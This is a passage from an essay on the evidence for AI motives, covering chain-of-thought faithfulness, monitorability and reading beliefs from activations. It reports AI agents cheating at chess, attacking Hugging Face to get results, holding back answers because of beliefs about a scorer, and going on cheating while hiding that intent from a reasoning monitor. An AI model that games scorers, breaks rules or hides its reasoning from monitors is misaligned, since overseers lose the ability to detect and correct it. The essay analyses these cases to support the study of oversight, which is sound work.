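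Researchers can also study models much more rigorously than anyone could study chimpanzees like Washoe, because they can rerun a model from the same starting point thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiments come close to the control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted, and Palisade ran 100,000 trials rather than relying on anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that some studies already met higher standards. They accept, for example, that o3 tended to cheat at chess, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

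The attack on Hugging Face weakens another part of the criticism, because it is evidence from outside a contrived scenario that agents will break rules to get a result. No experimenter had written a story to tempt the agents into misbehaving, and the damage was real. But the incident doesn't justify every description of their motives, and Terrace's lesson about measurement still applies. METR attributed motives to the agents based on an AI system's classification of text, without a comparison group of agents that had the same opportunity and didn't attack.

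### What a model writes about its reasons

Much of the evidence in these cases comes from *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer or action. This text resembles the information Armstrong and Mindermann wanted about how Alice decides to call at poker. But training also shapes the text, which can leave out how the model reached its answer.

Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers slipped a hint about the right answer into a question. The hint often changed the model's answer, but the model's reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of those cases. Some people have interpreted this omission as deception, but it is also consistent with the more ordinary explanation that the process that writes the reasoning doesn't record everything that influences the answer, as also happens when people explain their choices.

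In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its final answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The effect varied greatly between tasks. If changing the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't use that reasoning to reach it. Harding's account similarly requires that a system *use* the information an interpreter finds in its activations.

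By this standard, the reasoning from the Hugging Face incident seems fairly good evidence. The agents' stated belief about the scorer explains why they held back answers that would have earned full marks, and it predicts the sort of information they would look for next. That match would be hard to explain if the text had nothing to do with their choices. The agents also seem to have thought that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, which gave them less reason to disguise it. METR found much less reasoning about deceiving people, but this is weaker evidence, because the agents could have had that aim without writing about it.

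Developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by training on it. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. OpenAI says it tries to avoid training on chains of thought, but *monitorability*, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, can still vary between models. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in 2026, so investigators can't assume that the transcripts of later models will be as informative as those from July.

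### Reading attitudes from activations

An alternative is to look for beliefs and desires in a system's activations. Chalmers proposes this as a research programme in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A *propositional attitude* is a state such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a method that would list an AI system's important attitudes as they change over time. An entry might record that the system has the goal of passing a test and assigns a 90% probability to the scorer reading its transcript. He doesn't require the system to be conscious, only to have states that function enough like our beliefs and desires.

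Existing methods supply only parts of such a log. A sparse autoencoder might show that features for "scorer" and "transcript" are both active, but they would be active whether the agent believed the scorer would read its transcript, hoped it wouldn't, or wondered whether it would. A probe for truth covers only the statements that somebody chooses to test, and it may track a character's opinion instead of the truth, as some of Farquhar and colleagues' probes did. Chalmers also discusses chain of thought, which consists of whole sentences but may not match what happens inside the model.

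To judge whether a logging method is accurate, we need an account of what makes it true that a system has a given belief or goal. Chalmers turns to philosophical theories of content. Some base a state's content on what it carries information about, some on what training selected it to do, and others on the set of attitudes that makes best sense of the whole system. These theories can give different contents for the same activation, as they did for the frog that snaps at lead pellets. A log would therefore depend on a theory of content as well as on measurements, and the theory would be part of its decoding rule.

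The programme could still succeed, because researchers could derive predictions from a log and test them. They can already test activation oracles on models with planted behaviours and on untrained networks. They could test a log of an agent like those in July more directly. Suppose the log listed a desire to pass and a belief that the scorer would check how the agent had found its answer. An experimenter could change only the activations that supposedly represented this belief. If the log was right, the agent should then submit the answer it already had.
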